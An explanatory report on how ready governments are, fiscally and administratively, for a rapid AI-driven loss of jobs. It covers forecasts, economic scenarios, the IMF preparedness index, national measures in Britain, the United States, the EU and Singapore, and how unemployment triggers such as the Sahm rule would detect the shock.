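# Government preparedness and fiscal capacity for a rapid transition to high-level machine intelligence

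## What a rapid transition is and what it would ask of a government

A rapid transition to high-level machine intelligence is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence takes over much of the work people are now paid to do, within years instead of decades. People who lost their wages would look to the state for support, while many states would collect less from wage taxes, which supply a large part of their revenue. Preparedness means the authority, staff, plans, data and money that a government already has when the transition begins.

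Researchers disagree about whether or how soon such a transition will come. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, compares preparing for it with defense planning, where officials prepare for plausible and damaging contingencies without first agreeing how likely they are.

### Three overlapping terms, and the forecasts

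High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. In those run by the research group AI Impacts, it means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption," so HLMI could exist in a laboratory for years while employment barely changed. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined HLMI less strictly, as a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person.

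Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single definition. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, whereas HLMI must be able to do all of it. Transformative AI is usually defined by its effects, following Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In practice the terms overlap. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines transformative AI as machines that outperform people at every economically valuable task, which is nearly the definition of HLMI.

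For a finance ministry, the labels matter less than a distinction Sarma and colleagues draw between three stages: a capability exists somewhere, firms build it into their work, and productivity and jobs visibly change. Tax receipts and benefit claims move only at the third stage. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. The delay can be shorter for software because it spreads over networks that already exist, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

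The forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first AI Impacts survey, in which the combined forecast of 352 researchers was a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2061. A second survey, in 2022, put that date at 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, with a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027.

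Those dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the 50 percent date moved to 2116, though the two events sound almost identical. Asking for the probability by a fixed year, instead of the year for a fixed probability, doubled the forecast wait for HLMI from 17 years to 34. Answers this sensitive to wording are weak evidence of when HLMI will arrive. The 13-year shift between two nearly identical surveys is more useful because it shows how fast informed opinion was changing.

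AI has since advanced faster than many experts expected. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, was proved with AI in November 2026. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No system meets the HLMI definition, which covers physical work such as surgery and house wiring as well as coding.

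### Why speed matters more than the end state

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if it shrinks slowly enough. If a working life lasts forty years, roughly one worker in forty, or 2.5 percent, retires each year. An occupation that shrinks by 2 percent a year can therefore avoid dismissing anybody, because employers can leave posts empty and young people can train for something else. After twenty years, a third of the jobs are gone. If the same loss happens in three years, the occupation shrinks by more than 12 percent a year, about five times the rate of retirement. Both declines remove the same share of jobs, but only the faster one leaves many mid-career workers with mortgages and no pay.

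Retraining can also move only a limited number of workers at a time. *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of work by International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists, reports that about 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year in the Asian and Pacific economies they studied. The economists saw no drift toward occupations less exposed to AI.

The end state also matters. Growiec and colleagues expect labor's share of income to fall steeply once AI can replace people in all essential tasks. At that point there would be no jobs to retrain people for, and wages would stop being the main way households receive income. The speed of the transition still determines whether a government sets up another way to get income to households before or after they need it.

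### A range of outcomes to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers on slow and fast versions of the transition for the United States. It comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has a commercial interest in how powerful people take AI to be. One of the starting values in the paper's economic model is also based on records of how people use Claude. However, the paper includes its equations and parameters, and it attaches no probabilities to the scenarios.

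The model divides workers into two groups, those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and everyone else. Cognitive occupations account for 62 percent of jobs, and AI affects only these. Five inputs describe the technology: the share of all work that AI can affect, the share of that work for which people use it, the productivity gain from each use, the fraction of uses in which AI does the task outright instead of assisting, and the number of new human tasks that appear for each one automated. In mid-2026 the first two are 14 and 10 percent, so AI is used in 1.4 percent of work. The scenarios all start from this point and then diverge.

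| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | | |
| Work AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses that automate outright | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | | |
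| GDP against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

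Simple arithmetic shows roughly how automating tasks lowers the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers). In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of work and people use it for 40 percent of that, or 12 percent of all work. Three quarters of those uses are automation, so machines take over 9 percent of work. New tasks offset a quarter of that, leaving a net loss to labor of 6.75 percent. When a machine takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, however small the saving that prompted the switch. Reducing a labor share of 60 percent by 6.75 percent leaves about 56 percent, close to the model's full solution. This four-point fall over four years is slightly smaller than the fall in the American labor share over the four decades after 1980.

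As the retirement arithmetic suggests, unemployment depends on the speed of the transition. In the model, about 7 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs voluntarily each year, and employers who need fewer people start by not replacing them. Layoffs begin only when the surplus of staff exceeds the number of leavers. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by about 7 percent a year on average, and by more toward the end, because almost all of the divergence between scenarios comes after 2027. Workers also quit less when other jobs are hard to find, so attrition absorbs less of the surplus as the job market worsens. Workers who are laid off have to compete for jobs outside their field, where the model gives them much poorer odds than people with relevant experience.

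The form the damage takes depends on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay for cognitive work closes half the gap to its new market level each year. With fully flexible pay, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario is only 2.6 percent, but their wages end 42 percent below their path without AI. With very rigid pay, wages hold up and unemployment reaches 24 percent. A government that helps only the unemployed would miss most of the harm if pay is fully flexible.

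The extreme scenario also generates enough extra output to compensate the workers who lose income. Output is a third higher than it would have been without AI, but total labor income is almost exactly the same because nearly all the gain goes to capital. Keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Being able to afford this so easily depends on AI being very productive. In a variant where AI automates widely but brings modest gains, and new capital is slow to arrive, the same compensation would use up 84 percent of the extra output.

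The model leaves out recessions, financial trouble and robots. It may well understate unemployment in the fast case, because people in the model who lose their pay do not cut their spending in a way that costs others their jobs. The model also projects that wages outside the cognitive occupations rise by a third in the extreme scenario, which would be hard to sustain if machines became able to do physical work on a similar schedule.

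### What labor data show so far

Very little of this is visible yet. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (October 2026) that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market." She estimated that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. Exposure means only that AI could change the work, for better or worse.

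She also reported one exception, in Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 percent. Lee explains that IMF economists used about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 economies, up to April 2026, to compare occupations with high and low exposure within the same country, industry and month. The 10 percent is therefore a fall in advertised openings relative to less exposed occupations, not a loss of a tenth of jobs. The fall appeared when AI could manage tasks of about an hour and did not deepen as AI progressed to tasks of about a day. The roughly 6 percent of firms that asked for AI skills increased their hiring faster than others.

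A fall in job openings hurts people who are trying to get hired, and some evidence suggests that the young are affected. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, an IMF staff note (Jaumotte 2026), links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations where exposure to AI is high and AI complements workers poorly. The Bank of Korea counted 211,000 fewer jobs for people aged 15 to 29 between July 2022 and July 2025, nearly all of them in industries with high exposure, while jobs for people in their fifties rose by almost as many. Korean experts dispute how much of that AI caused. Interest rates were also high and the economy slowed in those years. The same doubt applies to the IMF's 10 percent figure.

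Economic data show little disruption so far, which could mean that AI's effects will stay small or that a much larger change is just beginning. Current data cannot show which is true, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios nearly coincide until 2027. According to Lee, the IMF's economists describe one fast path in which the effects appear all at once in the next recession.

### The steps of a response

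In a rapid transition, a government would have to do five things, and failing at any one would undermine the others. It would have to detect the change by distinguishing a lasting loss of work from an ordinary downturn. It would then have to decide to act, either through a legislature or under existing powers, and choose what support to offer and to whom. Finally, it would have to deliver that support and finance it while its tax receipts were changing.

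Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait for observed economic effects before making labor policy, unlike security policy, because economic effects leave more time to adjust. Waiting is sensible in a slow transition but riskier in a fast one, where the evidence may become clear only after layoffs have begun, and a new benefit would still need a law, a budget and a payment system.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Suppose two countries pass the same law granting a monthly payment to displaced workers. One has a current register of residents with their bank details and pays within weeks. The other lacks state capacity: it has paper lists and local offices with no staff to spare, and a year later half the money is still in the treasury.

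Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise revenue and to borrow on terms the government can sustain. A country that collects a third of its national income in tax and sells long-term bonds in its own currency has much more fiscal capacity than one that collects an eighth and borrows in dollars, even if the second country's agencies are well run.

Fiscal space is a narrower concept, meaning the room to spend more or tax less now without endangering solvency. The first of those two countries might have little of it if it already owes more than a year's income and lenders would demand sharply higher interest to fund another large deficit. Georgieva warns that countries will need fiscal space to cushion the most vulnerable, and that they face hard choices because debt is already high.

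### An illustrative shock

Estimates of lost revenue, added debt and benefit costs start from different assumptions, so a common scenario makes them easier to compare. Suppose that within a few years AI takes over work that now accounts for 10 percent of all wages. If labor receives 60 percent of national income, those wages equal 6 percent of national income. In the simplest case, total income stays the same and that 6 percent moves from workers to owners of capital, so the lost tax revenue depends on how the government taxes labor and capital income.

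The figure is an assumption for comparison, not a forecast. It is close to the 9 percent of the wage bill that machines take over in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, and far below the 27 percent in their extreme one. It is also a gross loss, which counts the wages displaced workers lose but not what they earn in new jobs or any increase in pay elsewhere. In the substantial scenario, those offsets leave total labor income slightly above what it would be without AI.

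The wage bill can fall by 10 percent without 10 percent of workers losing their jobs. Among a hundred people on equal pay, ten could lose their jobs, or twenty could lose half their wages. The total loss is the same, but unemployment insurance would cover the ten who lost their jobs but few of the twenty whose wages fell.

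## How ready governments are by current measures

Most published measures of national readiness for AI describe how easily a country could adopt the technology. They contain far less about whether its government could support people who lost their wages. Good networks and a competent civil service help with both, but a country that is ready to adopt AI can still be poorly prepared to support those people.

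### How the IMF scores 174 economies

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* gives each of 174 economies a score between 0 and 1, using data up to 2023. IMF staff take 29 indicators from eight institutions, such as the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, and convert each one to a common scale:

score = (country's value − lowest value in the sample) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

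If the least connected country has 10 internet users per 100 people and the most connected has 100, a country with 82 scores (82 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 0.8. The staff then average the indicators within each of four dimensions, and average the four dimensions to get the total. As a check, they tried principal component analysis, which weights indicators by how they vary together, and got equivalent results.

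The dimensions count equally but contain very different numbers of indicators, so a single indicator carries less weight in a dimension that has more of them. The weights below follow from the averaging.

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Internet users; fixed telephone lines; mobile subscribers; fixed broadband; wireless broadband; cost of access; secure servers; postal reliability; phone payments; online public services | 2.5% |
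| Human capital and labor market policies | Schooling and literacy; education spending; graduates' skills; digital skills; science and engineering graduates; women among those graduates; flexible wage setting; link between pay and productivity; labor mobility; retraining and job matching; social protection coverage | 2.3% |
| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending; scientific papers and patents in new technologies; credit to the private sector; tariffs; other trade barriers; movement of capital and people | 4.2% |
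| Regulation and ethics | Fit between the law and digital business; government effectiveness and accountability | 12.5% |

A hypothetical country with good networks and limited public benefits illustrates how the score is calculated. Its ten infrastructure indicators average 0.70, its six innovation indicators 0.55 and its two regulation indicators 0.65. Ten of its eleven human capital indicators average 0.60. The eleventh is social protection coverage, the share of people entitled to at least one public benefit. The country covers 40 percent of its people, which converts to 0.40 if the worst country covers nobody and the best covers everybody. Its human capital average is therefore 0.58, and its total score is 0.62.

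If the government then raised social protection coverage from 40 to 80 percent, a historic expansion of its welfare state, the total would rise to 0.63. If survey respondents instead raised their rating of how well the country's laws suit digital firms by the same 0.40, the total would rise to 0.67. Fixed telephone lines also carry slightly more weight than social protection coverage.

Vota (2026), in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, gives average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* lists Singapore at 0.80, Denmark at 0.78, the United States at 0.77, China at 0.63, India at 0.49 and Bangladesh at 0.38. Small differences mean little, because the 0.01 gap between Denmark and the United States is as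 large as the invented country's gain from doubling its benefit coverage. The IMF advises against using the index for ranking because several indicators are based on people's perceptions.

### What the scores leave out

The IMF describes its index as measuring preparedness to adopt AI, so leaving out other kinds of preparedness is not a flaw. But readers misinterpret the index if they take "preparedness" to mean that a country could handle whatever effects AI has on it.

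Five of the 29 indicators are fairly directly relevant to coping with a shock to jobs: social protection coverage, retraining and job matching, labor mobility, online public services, and the combined measure of government effectiveness and accountability. Even these are limited. The coverage indicator measures whether people fall under some scheme, but not how much it pays or how quickly. The retraining indicator is based on a survey of perceptions rather than counts of training places or results. The index has no indicator for the legal power to spend in an emergency, or for public debt, fiscal reserves, tax revenue or government borrowing costs, so a government close to insolvency could still score well.

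Some conditions that raise a country's score help firms adopt AI but may leave workers less protected. A country scores higher if firms can set wages freely, because they can then adjust pay as technology changes. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, that flexibility limited unemployment only by letting wages fall steeply. The IMF acknowledges part of this problem, noting that centralized bargaining can promote retraining and protect workers' rights. Credit to the private sector also raises a country's score, since firms can borrow to invest in AI. But that credit includes household debt, and households with large debts are least able to go without a wage.

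Singapore, at the top of the list above, had no standing unemployment benefit in 2023, the year the scores describe. It introduced one in April 2025, worth up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months, for people on low and middle incomes who lose a job involuntarily. But Singapore also has large state reserves, whose investment returns help pay for its budget every year. The IMF index does not account for either the missing benefit or the reserves.

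The other widely used index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Its *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024) combined 39 indicators in ten dimensions, covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. According to the report, this breadth often makes it impossible to trace a change in score to a particular policy, which seriously limits the index's use to a finance ministry trying to decide what to fix. Using AI well in public offices could help a government process a surge in benefit claims, but it would not provide the money to pay them.

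A newer IMF measure is narrower but more useful for deciding whether a country should put training first. The Skill Imbalance Index, which Jaumotte describes, compares a country's projected demand for new skills with the share of its graduates who have them, both relative to the United States. The advice is to prioritize education and retraining where demand is higher, and to help firms innovate and borrow so that they can hire where graduates outnumber openings, because more training does little for graduates whose skills nobody is hiring for. The index would help much less in a rapid transition, when demand for a skill could vanish before a course in it ended.

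### Whether a high score predicts a good response

No country has yet gone through mass job displacement by AI, so nobody can compare preparedness scores with how governments coped. The available evidence concerns the gains from AI. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, calls preparedness a key determinant of how much a country gains. Strong infrastructure, skills and institutions amplify the productivity effects, and gaps in these areas limit them.

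This finding is also the best argument for treating the indices as a guide to how well governments could protect people. If a country adopts AI badly, its workers could face competition from foreign firms that use it well, and the country could have little extra output from which to compensate them. Phone payments and online public services, which help businesses adopt AI, could also be used to deliver emergency payments.

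The scores may reflect policy choices as well as wealth. A World Bank blog post compares each country's IMF score with the score predicted by the sophistication of its exports, and treats a score above that prediction as a sign of deliberate policy. A higher score could have other causes, such as a small population that is cheap to connect, but the comparison is more informative than a ranking that rich countries always top. Vota sees merit in the order of priorities the index suggests, with networks and skills before research and regulation. He also points out that national averages hide people without access, and that perception surveys don't show whether a policy works or only exists on paper.

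*Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina 2024), which accompanied the index, urges advanced economies to expand their safety nets and train workers, and developing economies to build digital infrastructure and skills first. Melina estimates that AI could endanger 33 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 24 percent in emerging ones and 18 percent in low-income countries. The countries with the highest scores therefore also have the largest share of jobs at risk.

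### An assessment for advanced AI: Europe

The indices describe readiness for AI as it stood in 2023. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by RAND and the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, examines whether Europe is ready for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. According to the study, such systems could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

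Negele and colleagues conducted a narrative literature review of about 300 reports, papers and other materials, searching between July and November 2025 until new sources added little. They define preparedness as a combination of strategic awareness (whether officials can follow what the most advanced AI can do), competitive position and leverage, and the robustness of existing policy. They give no numerical scores, so readers have to judge how much weight each gap deserves. The core review covers only publications in English, a limitation because most governments on the continent it studies write their plans in other languages.

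On awareness, Negele and colleagues find that European officials often depend on outsiders for technical information because few leading AI firms are based in Europe. Britain has built substantial expertise in its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The EU's AI Office has a fairly large staff but a focused mandate and a limited budget. Germany does not take part in important international forums on AI safety.

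Europe's competitive position in AI is weak on most counts. At the time of the review, its best models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. It hosted about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75 percent in the United States, and EU start-ups attracted 6 percent of global venture funding for AI. Europe's strongest source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but geopolitical sensitivities limit how far European governments can use it.

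The EU's policy problem is mainly fragmentation. It has an AI Continent Action Plan and separate programs for investment, adoption and computing centers, which Negele and colleagues consider under-resourced and poorly coordinated across Commission departments and member states. Decisions that need consensus are slow in a crisis. Budgets can also be slow to adjust. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that she now expected this in 2026.

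Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to appoint someone with political authority and technical credibility, supported by a strong team, to produce an AGI Preparedness Report within months. The model is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. The new report would separate actions that need the EU from those that need national governments, and its authors would present it to the heads of government. Negele and colleagues argue that Europe would lose a great deal either by investing too early or by failing to secure access to the technology.

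The study is weak on income support because it defines preparedness in terms of chips, models and bargaining power. These matter a great deal for whether Europe captures the profits from AI, but they do not determine whether a laid-off clerk in Lisbon receives a payment next month. The questions for the proposed report include labor shocks and the state's capacity to deal with unforeseen problems, but the study itself does not compare benefit systems or public finances.

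### What four governments have put in place

Government preparations for the economic effects consist mostly of research and training. The table lists the main measures in three countries and the EU.

| | Who is responsible | Money and benefits | Provision for large job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI minister who attends cabinet; AI Economics Institute | £23 million for the institute; free AI training for adults | Contingency plan that the AI minister was drawing up in September 2026 |
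| United States | Labor Department, with a research hub assigned to it in 2025 | Retraining out of existing funds | Scenario planning by the hub |
| European Union | Several Commission departments; member states run benefits | Programs for AI investment, computing and adoption | None in the EU programs that Negele and colleagues review; they propose a study |
| Singapore | Existing employment and training agencies | Up to 6,000 Singapore dollars per jobseeker | The benefit introduced in 2025 |

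The American measures date from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan directed the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of AI impact. It created no new benefit, but it directed the department to use discretionary funds, where appropriate, for rapid retraining of displaced workers.

Research groups in Washington have proposed much more. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts possible policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues for helping workers now, even though the pace and size of job losses are uncertain. Congress would have to pass and fund many of these proposals before anyone could claim a payment.

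Singapore's benefit is the only item in the table that already gives cash to people who lose their jobs. But when it began, it was open only to people who had earned an average of 5,000 Singapore dollars a month or less, which excluded many of the professionals and managers whose work AI can do.

### Britain: an institute, a minister and an unfinished plan

Britain has the most visible institutions of the four. In June 2026 it announced the AI Economics Institute, which the government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* describes as a joint unit of the Treasury and the science department. Its staff will collect data on AI adoption, study particular occupations and groups of workers, and model AI's effects on the whole economy. The government modeled it on the AI Security Institute, with a mix of civil servants and outside specialists, and merged an existing Future of Work Unit into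 it.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and his new government disbanded the science department, which prompted an urgent question in the House of Lords (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). The institute therefore lost one of its two parent departments within weeks of its launch. The same month, the government appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet and a new Minister for the Future of Work. The research group IFOW, which supported the creation of this government machinery, welcomed both posts as the senior political ownership that a technological transition needs.

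By September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was calling a plan for severe disruption to jobs one of his top priorities. The plan could include changes to labor policy and regulation (Koopman, 2026, *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses*). Narayan said there was no evidence that AI had reduced employment overall, but that official figures might miss some of the effect. One technology company had told him it was hiring fewer people because it had automated some tasks, which would not show up in layoff statistics.

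Two months later the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, had to explain how it monitors graduate and entry-level jobs. In his answer, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), Andrew Western, a minister there, cited an extra £23 million for the institute, a taskforce on AI strategy that began work in July, and a goal of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. He did not name any figure that the department tracks, or a level of job losses at which it would act.

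The £23 million is reasonable for a research unit but tiny for preparing a benefits system. The department's budget was about £320 billion in 2025–26 (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*), so it spends £23 million roughly every forty minutes. The government has also done some low-cost planning. In July, its science office published five AI scenarios for officials to test policies against (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

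Attackers hit the department's computer systems on November 27, before the contingency plan was ready. Three days later, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that the attackers had used AI tools. He said in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that staff followed a well-rehearsed plan and took services offline. Regular payments continued, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. But people could not update a claim through the website or make a new one.

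The rehearsal counts as real preparedness because it kept payments going to existing claimants, but someone laid off that week could face a delay in applying. That delay would matter more if many people lost their jobs at once. A country earns a higher IMF score for putting public services online, but none of the 29 indicators covers what happens to benefit claims when those services go down.

Burnham announced four principles for AI in the same session: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification of developers' safety work, and maximizing benefits while reducing risks. In an exchange reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said they came out of talks with AI companies, other leaders and the AI Security Institute. None of the four deals with jobs or incomes. Khan notes that the government has not committed to new AI laws, and that Burnham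 admits he needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet.

Liz Kendall, formerly the cabinet minister responsible for AI, published a critique, *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), on the day of the hearing. She writes that AI must be a top priority for government and that "This has not been the case so far," a judgment that covers her own time in office. She wants a named AI minister in every department, as there was for Brexit, each with a strategy tied to the government's next spending review. She argues that one minister cannot lead the change alone, especially now that no department is dedicated to the work.

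Much of her article is about money for British AI companies, but she calls AI's effect on jobs arguably more pressing than the existential risks that dominate public debate. She also identifies a gap in British planning that *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) discusses. A recent official report on youth unemployment, by the former minister Alan Milburn, assumes there will be plenty of jobs for young people to move into. Milburn accepts that AI could greatly affect the labor market, but his report has no alternative plan if those jobs don't appear.

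## Detecting the shock and deciding to act

A contingency plan is useful only if officials know when to start it. Most governments monitor their labor markets with statistics designed to track recessions. Some are published within days and others take most of a year, and the fastest contain the least detail about who is losing work and why.

### How late each signal arrives

The table lists the main American signals. The third column compares each signal's delay with a fast transition, using the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. About 100 million Americans hold cognitive jobs. If the scenario's 21.5 percent fall in those jobs were spread evenly over 2028 and 2029, about 900,000 would disappear each month, or 30,000 a day.

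| Signal | Typical delay | Cognitive jobs lost meanwhile | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | None; employers warn 60 days ahead | – | Small employers, small layoffs, hiring freezes |
| Payroll tax withholding | 1 working day | 30,000 | Gives only a national total |
| New claims for unemployment insurance | 5 days | 150,000 | People who do not qualify, such as new graduates |
| Monthly surveys of households and employers | 3 weeks | 630,000 | Samples too small for most single occupations |
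| Surveys of firms' AI use | A few weeks | Under 1 million | Adoption, not its effect on jobs |
| Job openings and hires | 5 weeks | 1 million | No information on causes |
| Job counts from employers' insurance records | 5 months | 4.5 million | No breakdown by occupation |
| Pay by detailed occupation | 11 months | 10 million | Averages three years of responses |

Layoff notices are the only signal that comes before the job losses it reports. Federal law requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its form for employers to mark if automation contributed, but this relies on employers to report their own reasons. The notices also miss firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave, which they can do for a year or more. Hiring and job openings should therefore weaken before layoffs rise,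 which fits the fall in advertised openings that IMF economists found in Asia.

Tax withholding data arrive quickly because large employers must hand over the tax on wages within days of each payday, and the Treasury publishes its receipts on the next working day. But the daily figure does not break pay down by occupation. Britain's tax authority receives a record for each employee on or before payday, which allows breakdowns by age, region and industry, but the record does not state occupation either.

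The monthly surveys are more detailed but less reliable than their regular schedule suggests. The US has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the household survey. Britain's statistics office suspended its labor force estimates in October 2023 because too few people were responding. Revisions can also be large. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted jobs in March of that year by 911,000, about as many as would be lost in one month of the fast scenario.

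Data on AI use could give earlier warning, since firms have to adopt the technology before it can displace workers. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their AI use every two weeks, and some AI developers publish studies of how customers use their models, though they choose what to release and when. Neither source shows whether a firm that uses AI will employ fewer people.

Publication delays are only part of the problem, because one bad month is weak evidence of a shock. Officials would normally want at least three readings, and at the pace used in the table, another 2.7 million jobs would be lost while they waited. Agreeing on the cause can take even longer. The committee of economists that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

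### Waiting for evidence, building in advance

Sarma and colleagues argue that labor policy can wait for observed effects, because governments can measure job losses, wages and productivity and scale their help to the damage. Governments have to act earlier on security, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists.

The review says the government can wait to activate policies only if it has prepared them in advance. Room in the budget for larger unemployment benefits, places on retraining courses, and benefits that follow people between jobs all take years of legislative and administrative work. If that work starts only when layoffs begin, people will go without support when they most need it. The review also concedes that a graduated response assumes disruption spread over years, and that retraining and job matching could fail if disruption comes faster.

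Governments can therefore reasonably wait to spend, but waiting to build the administrative systems is a poor policy. If a payment system turns out to be unnecessary, the government will have paid to develop and maintain it, but could still use it in an ordinary recession.

The review is more cautious about automatic rules. It recommends setting triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research, but advises against tying specific responses to these "trip wires." AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests built to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. People also dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it.

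That objection is weaker for income support. There is no agreed measure of the share of AI research that machines do, but the unemployment rate has a fixed definition, and a statistics office calculates it independently of ministers. The United States already uses it to trigger extra weeks of unemployment benefits. In states that have adopted one optional rule, unemployed people can receive 13 more weeks when the state's average unemployment rate over three months reaches 6.5 percent and is at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

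The second condition would end the extra benefits too early in a lasting transition. If unemployment rose from 4 to 9 percent and stayed there, the rate would no longer count as an increase after two years, and the benefits would stop even though job prospects had not improved.

### One trigger worked through

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler rule in 2019 as a way to start automatic payments to households early in a recession:

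gap = average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous twelve months

The policy starts when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its recent low. Averaging filters out some of the sampling noise, and comparing with a recent low lets the rule work in countries or decades with different normal levels of unemployment.

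We can try the rule on one real episode and on Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, again assuming that the changes in the scenarios are spread evenly over 2028 and 2029.

| Case | What happens to unemployment | Does the rule start the policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2024 | Three-month average of 4.13%, against a low of 3.60% | Yes, with a gap of 0.53 | False alarm; no recession followed |
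| Substantial scenario | Rises about 0.4 points a year | No | Miss, although machines take over 9% of the wage bill |
| Extreme scenario | Rises about a third of a point a month | Yes, on the third month's data | Works, after about 2.7 million cognitive jobs have gone |
| Extreme scenario with fully flexible pay | Barely changes | No | Miss, although cognitive wages end 42% below their path without AI |

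Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the substantial scenario after about nine months, but would also cause more false alarms. How much those matter depends on the policy. If a false alarm triggers a $1,000 payment to each of 265 million adults, the mistake costs $265 billion. If it triggers 13 more weeks of benefits for people who have used up their regular entitlement, and 500,000 of them draw $450 a week, it costs about $3 billion, all of which goes to people without work. A sensitive trigger is therefore safer when it starts a policy that only people in difficulty can use.

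No unemployment threshold would solve the problem in the last row of the table, because the unemployment rate does not measure pay. It also leaves out people who have given up looking for a job. Tax withholding, which seems the obvious second indicator, would probably miss this shock too, because total labor income stays close to its path without AI even in the standard version of the extreme scenario. The combined pay of cognitive workers falls by roughly 30 percent, but rising wages in other occupations largely offset the loss.

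A rule that could detect such a fall would need monthly data on pay by occupation. A government could collect this by requiring employers to include each worker's occupation in their payroll tax reports. That would take new forms, new software at every employer and probably a new law, so it has to be set up beforehand. The trigger could then start support when either unemployment rose or pay dropped in a large group of occupations. This would miss fewer shocks than requiring both, but it would raise more false alarms.

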